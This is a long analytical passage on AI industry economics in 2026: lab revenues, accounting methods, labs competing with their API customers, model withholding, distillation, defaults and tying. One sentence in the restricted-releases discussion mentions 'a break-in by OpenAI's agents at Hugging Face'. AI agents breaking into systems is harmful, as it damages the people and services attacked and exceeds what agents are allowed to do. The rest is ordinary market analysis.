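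Ramp's and Vercel's data can both be right, because Ramp counts firms and Vercel counts tokens. A few software companies sending billions of cheap requests could account for most of Vercel's tokens while barely changing Ramp's count. Surveys of large firms are closer to Ramp's data. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* cites a Menlo Ventures survey in which open models' share fell from 19% to 13% and only 11% of firms' workloads changed vendor to save money. Wing invests in start-ups and Menlo owns part of Anthropic. The survey also probably predates the surge on Vercel.

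Open models can also hold down labs' prices without winning customers. Suppose an open model does a job for 10 cents, and a lab's better model saves the customer 30 cents of correction work. The lab can charge up to 40 cents and keep the customer. If the next open model needs only half as much correction, the most the lab can charge falls to 25 cents. Patience (2026) makes this argument about the labs' margins in *Edition 15* of his newsletter. On this argument, Ramp's adoption figures deserve less weight than they seem to, since a firm that threatens to leave and gets a discount still counts as a customer of the lab.

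Built-in AI is even harder to detect in such data. If an accountant stops buying ChatGPT because Copilot Chat comes with Office, Ramp's data would show only a cancelled subscription. In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee a month on AI, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was $10,200. That top 1% accounts for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. A free assistant could therefore replace most of what the typical firm buys and barely affect the labs' revenue. The labs have more to lose in programming, because engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Microsoft's withdrawal of Copilot Chat from larger firms is a natural experiment that could show whether the free version had been reducing the labs' sales.

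### What the labs earn

Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, giving outsiders their first detailed view of a frontier lab's accounts. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Third-quarter revenue alone was $17.0 billion, but quarter-over-quarter growth slowed to about 47%, from about 147% in the second quarter.

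Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, more than half of it from businesses. Revenue had almost tripled in a year, and The Next Web put the adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. Anthropic reported an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, or 11% of revenue, although the two companies may adjust their figures differently.

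Anthropic's filing shows a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but that figure is a poor guide to its finances because $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash accounting charge. Investors held notes that convert into shares, and the notes rose in value with the company. If a $1 billion note converts into shares now worth $3 billion, the company records a $2 billion loss without paying anyone. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the half-year at a positive $3.9 billion.

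Under standard accounting, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Cheap rivals were part of the reason. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an automated digest of a TechCrunch report, estimates that price cuts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million. Without the cuts, and with the same use, quarterly growth would have been about 52%. But the shortage of chips hurt Anthropic's profit far more than the price cuts did. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing power, more than eight times the effect of the price cuts.

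Slower growth also had causes unrelated to price. Mowshowitz blames the strength of OpenAI's Astra and a run of Claude models that customers disliked. By this account, customers left because a competitor's model was better, so they were not treating models as interchangeable commodities.

Neither lab gives a clean split between revenue from model access and revenue from products. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year in February, a pace equal to at least 13% of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue. Patience reports that two customers supplied about a fifth of first-half revenue. If either switched to a cheaper model, Anthropic could lose billions of dollars a year, and its costs would not fall with its sales. It has committed to $895.4 billion of computing power, about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.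 Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

#### Why the totals don't compare

Suppose a customer spends $100 on a lab's model through a cloud provider that keeps $20. The lab keeps $80 either way, but it reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost if it counts the sale in full, or $80 of revenue if it counts the sale net. Which method applies depends on whether the lab is the *principal*, which controls the service sold to the customer, or an *agent*, which helps another company make the sale. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum expected regulators and investors to examine this question closely.

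The choice of method can change how labs rank by revenue. A lab with $50 billion of direct sales and $20 billion through partners that keep a fifth has revenue of $70 billion by the full method and $66 billion by the net one. A rival with $68 billion of direct sales would rank behind it by the full method but ahead of it by the net one. The full method also lowers the lab's profit margin, because it adds the partners' share to both revenue and costs.

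Newspapers reported in September that OpenAI's revenue was running at $70 billion a year, but the figure later turned out to be about $50 billion. Axios explained in October that the higher number counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. The two ways of counting can give especially different totals for OpenAI because Microsoft stopped paying it a share of revenue in April. A sale of GPT-6 on Azure therefore adds its full price to the higher total and may add nothing to the lower one.

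Annual rates also distort comparisons, since a lab usually calculates its rate by multiplying its latest month's revenue by twelve. OpenAI's $10 billion quarter comes to $40 billion a year, but the annual rate it gave soon afterwards was $50 billion. Both are reasonable measures of a growing company, but it is misleading to compare one lab's quarter with another's best month.

### Commodity or premium

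Tunguz compares the labs to airlines, which have high costs and thin margins and sell much the same thing. As evidence, he cites falling prices and OpenAI's agreement to resell open-weight models through the hosting firm Baseten. A lab confident in its own models would have less reason to sell other people's. When OpenAI announced the Luna price cut, it said Luna matched the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. This also supports his case, since any lead a lab builds seems to lose most of its value within a year.

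The best evidence for a lasting premium is that firms keep spending most of their money on the most expensive models. Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% the month before, despite cheaper alternatives and company-wide defaults. Total spending has also grown while prices fell. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* puts firms' spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's. Wing cites similar growth to argue that buyers pay for capability rather than tokens. But that growth includes many first-time buyers and new uses, so it is weak evidence of whether existing customers would pay the same for a model that was no longer the best.

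Each interpretation fits a different part of the market. Models for summaries, sorting and routine code are already close to a commodity, and the 80% price cut was in this segment. Customers still pay several times more for the newest models, but they switch when another lab's model is better, so a lab needs a better model every few months to keep charging more. That favours companies that can afford to keep developing new models, and platform companies can fund them with profits from their other businesses.

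New uses may expand the market for cheaper models. Customer service made up 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian expects such work to go to cheaper, faster models. Competition is also growing. By October, SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, had sold to 6.3% of the businesses in Ramp's data, up 2.2 points in a month. Anthropic had sold to 44.8% and OpenAI to 40.6%. Du estimates that OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% in early 2026.

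Forkast reports that Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash in September at 75 cents per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, and that both rates will double on 1 January 2027. The increase will test how much pricing power a platform company has over cheap models. If customers stay at the higher price, they value something about the model or Google that rivals don't offer, but if Google extends the discount, competition is probably limiting what it can charge.

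## Labs that compete with their own customers

Frontier labs can make up for falling API prices by selling finished products, often to the people their API customers serve. When Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, one of its best customers was Cursor, a code editor that ran largely on Claude. A year later, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together held more than 70% of it. OpenAI also sells a programming agent, Codex, and in February 2026 it launched Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and supervise agents that do office work.

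### Why labs sell products

Suppose a company charges each user $20 a month for a coding tool, pays a lab $12 of that for tokens and spends $3 on everything else. Running the model costs the lab $6. Each month, the lab makes $6 per user and the company makes $5. If the lab sells an equally good tool at the same price, with the same $3 of other costs, it makes $11 per user.

The gap widens when tokens get cheaper. If competition pushes the price of those tokens down to $7, the lab makes only $1 as a supplier but still makes $11 from its own tool, as long as people keep paying $20. That price may not hold, because the rival tool's owner now pays only $7 for tokens and can afford to charge less. Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton whom Brookings cites, argues that if selling models becomes a low-margin business, labs will need income from applications to justify their spending on data centres.

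A lab that sells through someone else's tool is also easy to replace. A programmer whose editor offers several companies' models can switch from Claude to GPT in a menu, while leaving Claude Code means learning a new tool. Tunguz thinks models have become commodities, so he advises labs to own the interface that customers use. He also wants them to collect routing data, the records of which model handled each request, because it can make future models cheaper to train.

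A lab learns more from its own tool than from an API. Through the API, it receives a question and sends back code. Claude Code works in the terminal, where programmers run commands and test their changes, so it can also record whether the code ran and what the programmer did next. *Anthropic's Claude Code vs Cursor*, a short analysis by the research firm Sacra, lists this first-hand data and a higher margin as the gains from selling a tool directly. Business customers often forbid suppliers to train on their work, so Anthropic can't train on all of this data.

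Competing with customers was riskier for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Sacra estimates that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from the API in March 2025, much of it through tools such as Cursor and Windsurf. OpenAI got about two thirds of its revenue from ChatGPT and one third from the API in early 2026, according to *The Inference Bottleneck*, so a smaller share of its revenue was at risk.

Labs first competed with their customers in programming, then moved into other fields. In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell information services to lawyers and other professionals, fell sharply. Brookings thinks investors overreacted, since most law firms will still want an outside vendor to check and maintain the software they rely on.

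### When worse service for rivals pays

A lab that supplies its competitors could give them slower replies, shorter input limits or fewer features than its own product gets. The economist Gaston Besanson worked out when this would be profitable in *The Inference Bottleneck*. In his model, one company sells an API and runs its own app, and several identical rivals build apps on that API. The company chooses the service that its own app and its rivals each get. Rivals then decide whether to enter the market, and customers choose among the apps.

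In this model, the seller gives rivals worse service than its own app when

a × m × s × (1 − s + r) > p × k × e / q

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Weight of model service in the quality of an app | 0.5 |
| m | Seller's profit on each user of its own app | $20 |
| s | Share of customers who choose the seller's app | 0.3 |
| r | Share who choose any one rival's app | 0.1 |
| p | What each rival pays for the API | $2 |
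| k | Chance that a rival enters the market | 0.8 |
| e | Percentage rise in that chance when service improves by 1% | 1 or 1.5 |
| q | Quality of the service a rival gets, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |

The left side is what the seller's app gains from a difference in service. Better service for its own app attracts customers who would have chosen another app or none (the 1 − s part). Worse service for a rival sends some of that rival's customers to the seller's app (the r part). The right side is the API income at risk, because some rivals will stay out of the market or leave it if the service is poor.

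With the example values, the left side is 0.5 × 20 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 2.4. If e is 1, the right side is 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 0.8, or 2.0, so giving rivals worse service is profitable. If e is 1.5, the right side is 3.0, so it is not profitable. The two sides are equal when e is 1.2.

| Case | App profit (left side) | API income (right side) | Do rivals get worse service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | Yes |
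| e = 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | No |
| e = 1.5, API price halved to $1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | Yes |
| e = 1.5, app profit doubled to $40 | 4.8 | 3.0 | Yes |

The third row connects this model to the price cuts of 2026. When API prices fall, a lab has less income to lose by serving its rivals badly. But cheap models from other sellers also make it easier for rivals to leave, which raises e. With the price halved, e would have to rise above 2.4 to keep service equal. Which effect is stronger will vary by product, since e is high for an app that can use any of five models and lower for a tool that its makers have tuned to Claude for a year.

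In the example, 2.1 of the 2.4 on the left side comes from improving the seller's own app and 0.3 from making a rival's worse, so most of the gap comes from the seller spending more on its own service. A seller that only worsened one rival's service would gain 0.3 and lose 2.0, before counting any saving on computing. Besanson's condition is best read as a test for unequal service rather than for sabotage.

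Besanson's two-period extension is more worrying for app companies. In the first period, the seller treats rivals well, and they spend money building on its API. In the second, it worsens their service until they are only just willing to stay. If a rival could make $10 million a year with another supplier but switching would cost $3 million, the seller can push the rival's profit down to $7 million before the rival leaves.

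#### How far to trust the model

The model's main limitation is that it has only one seller. Besanson includes the option of going to another lab in e, and leaves a version with several competing sellers for later work. Rivals in the model also pay a fixed amount for the API, however many users they have. Real labs charge by the token, so a rival that loses users because of poor service also buys fewer tokens. The model leaves out this lost revenue and so overstates how profitable discrimination would be.

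The estimates for real companies deserve little weight. On the scale from 0 to 1, *The Inference Bottleneck* puts the gap in service at 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. The gap should equal the difference between the two sides of the condition, divided by a cost constant that Besanson sets at 1. With the values given for Google (a of 0.80 and m of 0.40), the left side can't exceed 0.16 for any possible market shares, so the gap can't be 0.27. The ceiling for OpenAI is 0.19, slightly below its estimate of 0.20. Besanson calls these figures illustrative, and several of the inputs are judgements rather than measurements.

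Besanson also found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic favoured Claude Code over other tools built on its API. Before the next version came out, some developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 was getting worse and suspected Anthropic of moving computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately.

A shortage of computing power could produce the same complaints. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* points out that Anthropic had struggled with capacity for months and that its limits on Claude Code reduced the load. Those limits fell on subscribers to Anthropic's own product, which we wouldn't expect if Anthropic were trying to favour it. When Anthropic got more computing power from SpaceX, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits and substantially raised API limits for its Opus models.

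An outsider could test for unequal service by sending identical requests through a lab's own app and its API at the same time of day for several months, then comparing speed, errors and limits. The comparison would be imperfect because the app adds its own instructions, stored answers and search results to each request. Still, it would be hard to attribute a gap to a capacity shortage if the gap persisted when the lab had plenty of capacity.

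In April 2026 Anthropic stopped heavy users of other companies' agents from running them on flat-rate Claude subscriptions (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch*). Suppose a programmer with a $100 monthly subscription uses tokens that would cost $400 at API prices. The programmer would pay $100 with Claude Code but $400 with a competing agent, plus anything the agent's maker charges. Anthropic had an ordinary reason for the change, since it can lose money on agents that run all day under a flat fee, but the change still made competing tools more expensive relative to its own.

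Large customers may also face higher prices as they grow. Parekh cites a report by The Information in which managers at three software firms said that Anthropic ends a customer's discount when the customer reaches the usage limit in its contract. The customer then has to negotiate a new deal or pay more. An app company that does unexpectedly well could reach that limit just as it becomes a serious competitor to Anthropic.

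### Windsurf loses its supply

In the clearest case of a lab restricting an app company, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in June 2025, with little notice. Windsurf, whose coding tool competed with Cursor, had reached annual revenue of about $100 million, and the press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy it. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote that "we wanted to pay them for the full capacity", according to The American Bazaar. Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other companies that hosted the model, but not enough. Windsurf users could connect their own Anthropic accounts to use the newer Claude 4 models, as Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) explains.

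The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave two reasons for the cut. The main one was OpenAI's expected purchase of Windsurf, because he thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to supply OpenAI with Claude. He also said that computing power was short and that Anthropic wanted to use it for lasting partnerships.

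The two reasons fit together. When capacity is short, serving Windsurf means turning away someone else, and a customer about to join OpenAI will probably stop buying Claude soon. Anthropic would have had reason to give Windsurf low priority even without a coding tool of its own. But Claude Code was four months old and aimed at the same programmers, so Anthropic also stood to gain from a weaker Windsurf. Kaplan's account doesn't rule out that motive. OpenAI's purchase fell through after Windsurf had already lost much of its supply because of it.

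Anthropic cut off two more companies' access to Claude, according to Brookings. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI, which had been using Claude to compare GPT-5 with its competitors before launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, the maker of Grok, whose engineers were using Claude through Cursor. All three companies either made rival models or were expected by Anthropic to belong to a company that did. Anthropic did not cut off Cursor, the independent tool that competed most directly with Claude Code.

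Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", and Brookings reads this as broad enough to cover a coding, legal or financial app that competes with one of Anthropic's. The Google and OpenAI terms that Brookings quotes are narrower and forbid customers to develop competing models. App companies that build on Claude therefore depend on Anthropic choosing not to enforce its broader clause.

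Brookings doubts that cutting off an app company would work for long while good alternatives exist. A coding tool that lost Claude could switch to GPT or Gemini, or to an open-weight Chinese model if all three labs refused it. Windsurf had alternatives too, but its customers had chosen Claude models in its menu. A supplier that cuts off access with a few days' notice can do damage before anyone has had time to retest a product on another model.

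### Canva, Harvey and Cursor

Canva, an Australian company that makes a popular design tool, faced a milder version of this problem in 2026. It uses Anthropic's models, and its core features now compete with an Anthropic app, according to 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site that retells reporting by The Information. Anthropic's products include Claude Design. The article mentions no cut in Canva's access. The danger for Canva is that its payments to Anthropic help fund a competitor.

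Canva has some protection because people use it for its templates, stored designs and shared brand material as well as for generating pictures and text. In Besanson's terms, *a* is lower for a design tool than for a coding agent, so worse model service would drive away fewer users. Claude Design also has to attract people who may already pay for Canva.

Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, and Cursor have started training their own models to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information expects more developers to follow, according to 龙. An app company can adapt an open-weight model to one kind of work and keep paying a lab to handle the hardest requests. Martin Casado, a venture investor quoted by Brookings, sees an "80% chance" that a start-up approaching his firm uses a Chinese open model.

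An app company also has training data that suits the task. Harvey can see which passages lawyers correct, and Cursor can see which suggestions programmers accept. Anthropic gets the same kind of records from Claude Code. If an app company pays a lab $100 million a year, and a small in-house model takes over requests that make up 40% of that bill, the company would pay the lab $60 million instead. Those requests might be 70% of its total. The company would also have to cover the cost of training and running its own model.

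Competing with customers costs labs sales. A lab can gain $11 a month from a user it wins with its own tool and still end up worse off if the companies that make the other tools respond by moving most of their requests elsewhere.

Cursor has trained a model of its own. SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, has also bought the company, according to the title of a report that Sacra cites. Cursor's position now looks much like the one Windsurf seemed to be heading for in 2025, and Kaplan's argument about selling Claude to OpenAI would apply to Cursor too. But Anthropic has more to lose this time, because Cursor is a much larger channel to programmers than Windsurf was and SpaceX supplies some of Anthropic's computing power.

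### Copying a model through its answers

Labs also worry that customers will copy their models by distillation, which means training a competing model on the original's answers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $80,000 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2. The copier still needs a reasonably good starting model and the computing power to train it, but avoids much of the original lab's research spending.

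Apple distilled Gemini models with Google's permission, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid distillation in their terms. They can also limit how much each account uses and look for suspicious patterns, but someone copying a model can spread questions over many accounts, and a large batch of varied questions can look like traffic from a busy app. A former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation completely is basically impossible.

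The rules also make rival companies cautious about using the labs' products. According to Huxiu's *AI大厂，正在互相设防* (2026), The Information reported in June 2026 that Meta was limiting its employees' use of Claude and Codex in building models. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, suggests that Meta wanted to keep outside models' output out of its development work because it could cause legal disputes. Google had already barred most employees from using Claude Code and Codex on security grounds, though some teams at Google DeepMind, its AI research division, kept using Claude Code.

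Anthropic also treats copying as a safety problem. In an August 2026 report on catastrophic risks, it warned that a copied model could inherit the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Supporters of open models answer that defenders need capable models too. They point to a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and argue that open models help developers resist such attacks. Both arguments can be true because the same model can find weaknesses for attackers to exploit or defenders to fix.

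If a lab sold only products, without API access, copying its models would be slower and more expensive but still possible. People can save what ChatGPT writes just as they can save API output. But a product reveals less when it returns a finished spreadsheet instead of a detailed answer, and usage limits on each subscriber make it harder to collect millions of examples.

### Restricted releases

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone but limited a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about twelve partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. It restricted Mythos for security reasons, because the model was unusually good at cyberattacks. *The Inference Bottleneck* treats withholding a better model as a different way to disadvantage competitors from serving them the same model more slowly. Competing labs can win over customers who get slow service by offering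 faster service, but the advantage from withholding a better model lasts until the lab releases it or someone else matches it.

Besanson nevertheless thinks Project Glasswing looked like a real safety measure. Anthropic published its reasons, included Google and Microsoft among the partners, and committed to a wider release once it had suitable safeguards. A lab trying to protect its own products would have had little reason to give its best model to two of its largest competitors. Anthropic did widen access later. When it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said they were the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

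龙 reports that the Trump administration also pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some models in stages, with customers approved one at a time, because it was concerned that criminals would use them.

Safety restrictions can still help a lab's own products. Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable's cybersecurity skills, but a lab doesn't need to weaken the model inside an app it controls, because it can monitor and limit how people use the app. A start-up selling security software built on Fable would then compete with an unweakened model in the lab's own security product, even if the start-up were just as careful with its users. Anthropic now lets trustworthy outside companies apply for the stronger model, which removes much of this advantage if the lab approves its competitors as readily as anyone else.

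### Would labs keep their best models for themselves?

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* makes the commercial case for going further. One or two labs with a large lead could sell access at a high markup, but if several labs were level, none could charge much for access, and the profit would go to whoever made the best products and owned the computing power. Big Technology places OpenAI and Anthropic in between, with narrow leads. A lab in that position may do best to use its newest model only in its own products, so that competitors would have to match them with older technology.

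The weak point in this argument is that the leading lab's lead is narrow. Suppose OpenAI kept its best model to itself and Anthropic went on selling one that was nearly as good. App companies would move to Anthropic, so OpenAI would lose their payments without weakening their products much. Each lab would like the other's customers to have worse models, but neither can bring that about alone. The argument works better if both labs withhold their best models at about the same time. Even then, Meta, Google and the sellers of Chinese open models could supply the developers the labs had cut off.

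The lost revenue would be large. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 60% of it came from model access, and 70% of that from the most capable models (close to their share of business spending in Ramp's data), those models brought in $7.1 billion that quarter. If half of the customers using those models accepted an older model at the same price and the other half left, Anthropic would lose about $3.6 billion a quarter, or $14 billion a year. That is more than five times Claude Code's annualized revenue in February, although Claude Code has probably grown a lot since then. Products have higher margins than model access, so they wouldn't have to replace every dollar of lost sales, but they would have to grow very quickly.

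Anthropic could survive such a fall for a while, because it has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. The fall would be harder to explain to shareholders, because the company has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power and would have fewer paying customers to cover the bill. 龙 adds that a leading API seller that shut out its competitors this way would invite antitrust investigations.

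Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has rejected the idea of withholding the company's best AI. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, according to Big Technology, and he called a concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". He had good commercial reasons to say so, since developers would start leaving at once if they expected OpenAI to withdraw its models. But OpenAI earns more from ChatGPT than from its API, so it would lose less than Anthropic by withholding models, which makes his statement a little more credible than the same one from Anthropic would be.

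By November 2026 the strongest pressure to withhold models came from safety concerns. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside both companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. One proposal was to keep the models inside the labs but let outsiders benefit from them through products for business, science and mathematics.

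That proposal would put a lab in nearly the same position as Big Technology's commercial strategy, for a different reason. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two motives apart, but one sign would be whether the lab also held back its own use of the model. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed early training on a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. If a lab called a model too dangerous for customers but quickly built it into a dozen of its own products, the commercial explanation would be more convincing.

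Labs can also use their best models for their own research, which earns nothing directly. Mowshowitz describes the central plan in Anthropic's stock-market filing as "closing the loop", which means using AI to develop better AI. A model that speeds up a lab's research may be worth more to the lab than any customer would pay for it, especially when serving customers takes chips away from researchers. This gives labs a reason to use a model themselves for some months before selling it. It is a weaker reason never to sell the model, because once the next one is ready, the lab loses little by selling the old one.

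Labs therefore seem less likely to withhold models permanently than to delay each release for longer and give the strongest versions to approved customers. A safety rule that bound every lab could change this, because a lab that held back a model would no longer risk losing customers to a competitor. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will not slow down on its own.

### The same choice with less at stake

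A platform company that keeps its best model for its own products gives up much less than a lab does. Suppose a lab sells $40 billion of model access a year and a platform sells $4 billion. Each makes 40 cents of profit on every dollar of sales and would lose a quarter of those sales by withholding its best model. The lab would lose $4 billion of profit and the platform $400 million. If the lab makes $8 billion of profit a year from its products, that profit has to rise by half to make up the loss. If the platform makes $60 billion from its products, a 0.7% rise is enough. This is the earlier comparison between licence fees and rent dissipation, applied to a lab that both sells its model and makes products that compete with its customers'.

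Meta is the clearest example of a lab that competes with its own customers. It kept Muse Spark from most developers for three months in 2026 and reserves Wonder Full, its strongest model, for subscribers to its own programming tool. Patience even claims that Meta makes no money directly from either the model it sells or the one it gives away. Meta does charge developers for Muse Wonder, but stopping would have little effect on its quarterly revenue of more than $60 billion.

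Google is closer to the labs. Its cloud division now earns more than a quarter of Alphabet's operating income, partly by selling Gemini, so holding Gemini back would be expensive. Anthropic has no comparable business. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic has no plan to sell advertising and owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power. All three also resell Claude. If Anthropic withdrew its best model from their clouds, they would still collect what it owes them, and they could offer their own models to the customers who lost access.

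A platform company may also gain less than a lab by keeping a model to itself. People open WhatsApp because their friends are there and use Word because their colleagues do, so a better model would bring in few new users. By contrast, a programmer choosing between Claude Code and Cursor cares a lot about which model writes the code. The companies that can most easily forgo selling a model are often those whose products depend on it least.

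## Defaults, bundles and competition law

Even a platform company with a mediocre model can influence which models people use. Apple decides which assistant opens when an iPhone owner holds down the side button, and Microsoft decides what comes with Word. OpenAI and Anthropic may build better assistants, but people still have to find them, install them and pay for the full version.

### What comes with the phone

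The *default* assistant is the one that responds when the user hasn't chosen another. It often also has permission to read and act in other apps, which lets it open a supermarket's app and fill the basket rather than only explain how to order groceries. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes abilities that Gemini had on Android phones in July 2026 and that user-installed assistants mostly lacked.

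| What Gemini can do | How it works |
|---|---|
| Answer to "Hey Google" with the screen off | A detector listens for the phrase all the time |
| Open when the user holds down the home button | Google reserves the gesture for its own services |
| Offer a flight number from an email when the user's partner asks for it | Android gives Gemini access to the screen, sensors and data that apps store on the phone |
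| Order everything on a shopping list | Gemini operates the shop's app in a separate window, as a person would |

A platform company also sets the price of the bundle. Microsoft can add an assistant to its office suite at little or no extra charge, but a lab has no such suite.

The best measurements of a default's effect come from search engines. The European Commission found in its 2018 decision against Google that in 2016 Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android phones, which came with Google Search, but less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. People who bought Windows phones may have already preferred Microsoft, so the gap may overstate the default's effect. In his 2024 ruling against Google, the American judge Amit Mehta cited Google's estimate that it would lose 60 to 80% of its searches on iPhones if Apple made another engine the default. That estimate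 avoids the problem because it considers the same phone owners under a different default.

Defaults may work differently for assistants. ChatGPT built its audience without being the default on any phone, but it did so when Siri couldn't do most of what ChatGPT could. A default probably matters much more when the phone's built-in assistant is nearly as good as the one in the app store, and Gemini on Android and the rebuilt Siri have been closing that gap.

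### Does tying add any profit?

*Tying* means selling one product only to customers who also buy another. Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago argued from the 1950s that a monopolist can't gain a second monopoly profit this way, because customers will pay only so much for the two products together.

Suppose each customer values an office suite at $30 a month and an AI assistant at $10. Only one company sells the suite, which costs nothing to supply, while many firms can supply an assistant for $4. If the company sells the suite alone, it earns $30 per customer, and competition holds the price of assistants at $4, so each customer gains $6 from buying one. If the company sells the suite only with its own assistant, it can charge at most $34, because a customer who refuses the bundle can still gain $6 from another firm's assistant. Supplying the assistant costs the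 company $4, so it still earns $30 per customer.

In *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990), the economist Michael Whinston showed that this conclusion depends on rival assistants staying in the market. They may leave if each maker has large fixed costs, such as the cost of training models. Suppose the company now faces one rival, whose better assistant is worth $12 to each customer and also costs $4 to serve. The rival needs a profit of $100 million a month to pay for its next model. When the products are sold separately, the rival can charge $6, win every customer and earn $200 million a month, since the company can't profitably sell its own assistant below $4.

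If the company sells only the pair, customers who want the rival's assistant must either give up the suite or pay for a second assistant that adds only $2 of value. The company cuts the price of the pair to $32. Even if the rival charges only its cost of $4, a customer who chooses it over the pair is no better off. The rival earns nothing and can't afford its next model. Once the rival is gone, the company can charge $40.

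| Per customer, each month | Company's profit while the rival competes | Company's profit after the rival leaves | Rival's profit before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold separately | $30 | $36 | $2 |
| Sold only as a pair | $28 | $36 | $0 |

While the rival is there, tying costs the company $2 per customer, so it is profitable only if the rival leaves. Customers then lose the better assistant and their $6 gain. Merely threatening a price war wouldn't drive the rival out, because the rival would know that the company loses money on every assistant it sells below cost. The tie is a credible threat only if it is hard to undo. Software ties are often easy to undo, as Microsoft's quick retreat over Copilot Chat showed.

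The rival also survives if it has enough customers outside the tie. At $2 per customer, it needs 50 million, so it stays in business if the tie covers 40 million of the 100 million customers but not if it covers 60 million.

#### A phone, a messaging app and an office suite

Apple profits from good assistants made by other companies, because they make an iPhone more useful and Apple can collect some of that value through the phone's price or a commission on subscriptions. Whinston found that if a second product is useful only with the monopolist's own, the monopolist has no need to tie the two together. But ChatGPT also works on Android phones and laptops. If an assistant that knows someone's habits works on any device, that person can leave the iPhone more easily. Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman showed in 2002 that a monopolist may tie products to stop a complement from growing into a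 threat to its main product.

The Chicago argument is weakest in a case like WhatsApp's, which differs from the example because both the app and the assistant are free. If an assistant's user is worth $3 a month in advertising, rivals would normally cut prices until they had given away most of the $3 to win that user, but they can't easily charge less than nothing. Jay Pil Choi and Doh-Shin Jeon showed in 2021 that tying can be profitable in such a market, because the company that ties its products gains users without provoking a price cut.

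The office suite is closest to Whinston's example, since customers pay for it every month. OpenAI and Anthropic have many customers outside Microsoft's suite, so a Copilot bundle is unlikely to push either below the scale it needs. The bundle is a much greater threat to a small firm that sells only meeting summaries to Office users.

### WhatsApp

Until 2026, WhatsApp users could message ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke. These assistants connected through the WhatsApp Business API, which shops and airlines use to answer customers. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms that banned general-purpose assistants from 15 January 2026, leaving Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp. Businesses could still use AI to serve their own customers.

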